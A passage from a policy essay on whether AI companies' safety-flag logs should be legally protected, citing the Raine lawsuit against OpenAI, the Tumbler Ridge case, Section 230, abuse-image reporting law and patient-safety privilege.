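Companies have a serious objection to these logs, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand internal records, and a safety flag is evidence that the company knew about a danger. The Raine family uses flags this way in its lawsuit against OpenAI, under a heading that says OpenAI detected the crisis and put engagement first. That argument would be weaker if OpenAI had never scored the messages. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to raise its thresholds, monitor fewer conversations, or keep reviewers' opinions out of writing, and would have more reason to do so if the records were permanent and signed.

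There is a precedent for the law discouraging companies from monitoring their own services. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Four years earlier, CompuServe had escaped liability in a similar case because it did not review what users posted. The US Congress responded to the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230, which among other things protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

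One reply is to make flagging a legal duty, so that a company gains nothing from ignorance. American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they know of it but does not require them to look for it, which gives them a reason not to search. In practice, many large services search anyway and file tens of millions of reports a year. Reputation and conscience evidently motivate them, but abuse images are an unusually clear case and many safety flags are not. A duty to run certain classifiers and record their thresholds would be easier to enforce than a duty to catch every threat. A decision log would help with enforcement by showing a sudden rise in a threshold or fall in flags, though it could not reveal that a company had decided not to build a monitor at all.

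A second reply is to let only inspectors read the log, which would give a company less reason to fear its own records. The Tumbler Ridge ruling shows how easily that restriction can fail once the records are part of a court case. Neither an operator nor an escrow agent can guarantee by contract that a court will never open the records. Only legislation could do that, and it would deprive families like the Raines of evidence.

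A narrower protection would cover the act of detecting. The law on abuse images shields services from most lawsuits over the reports they make, unless they act with malice or recklessness. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms do not lose their liability exemption merely because they search for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. A 2005 American law also protects the analyses of medical errors that hospitals send to patient safety organisations. These analyses are privileged, which generally keeps them out of lawsuits, but the patient's original medical record stays available to the court. Under a similar rule for classifiers, a court could see a classifier's score and the decision that followed, but not a company's later study of why its classifier missed something.

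The protection should stop there. A rule that also excused a company for ignoring its own flags would remove the reason to act on them, and failure to act on flags was alleged in both the Raine and the Tumbler Ridge cases. But a company that fears lawsuits over missed threats may also refer too many harmless people to the police, and the log would then be needed to show how many. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that under its new rules it would report such conversations to the police, according to CIPPIC.
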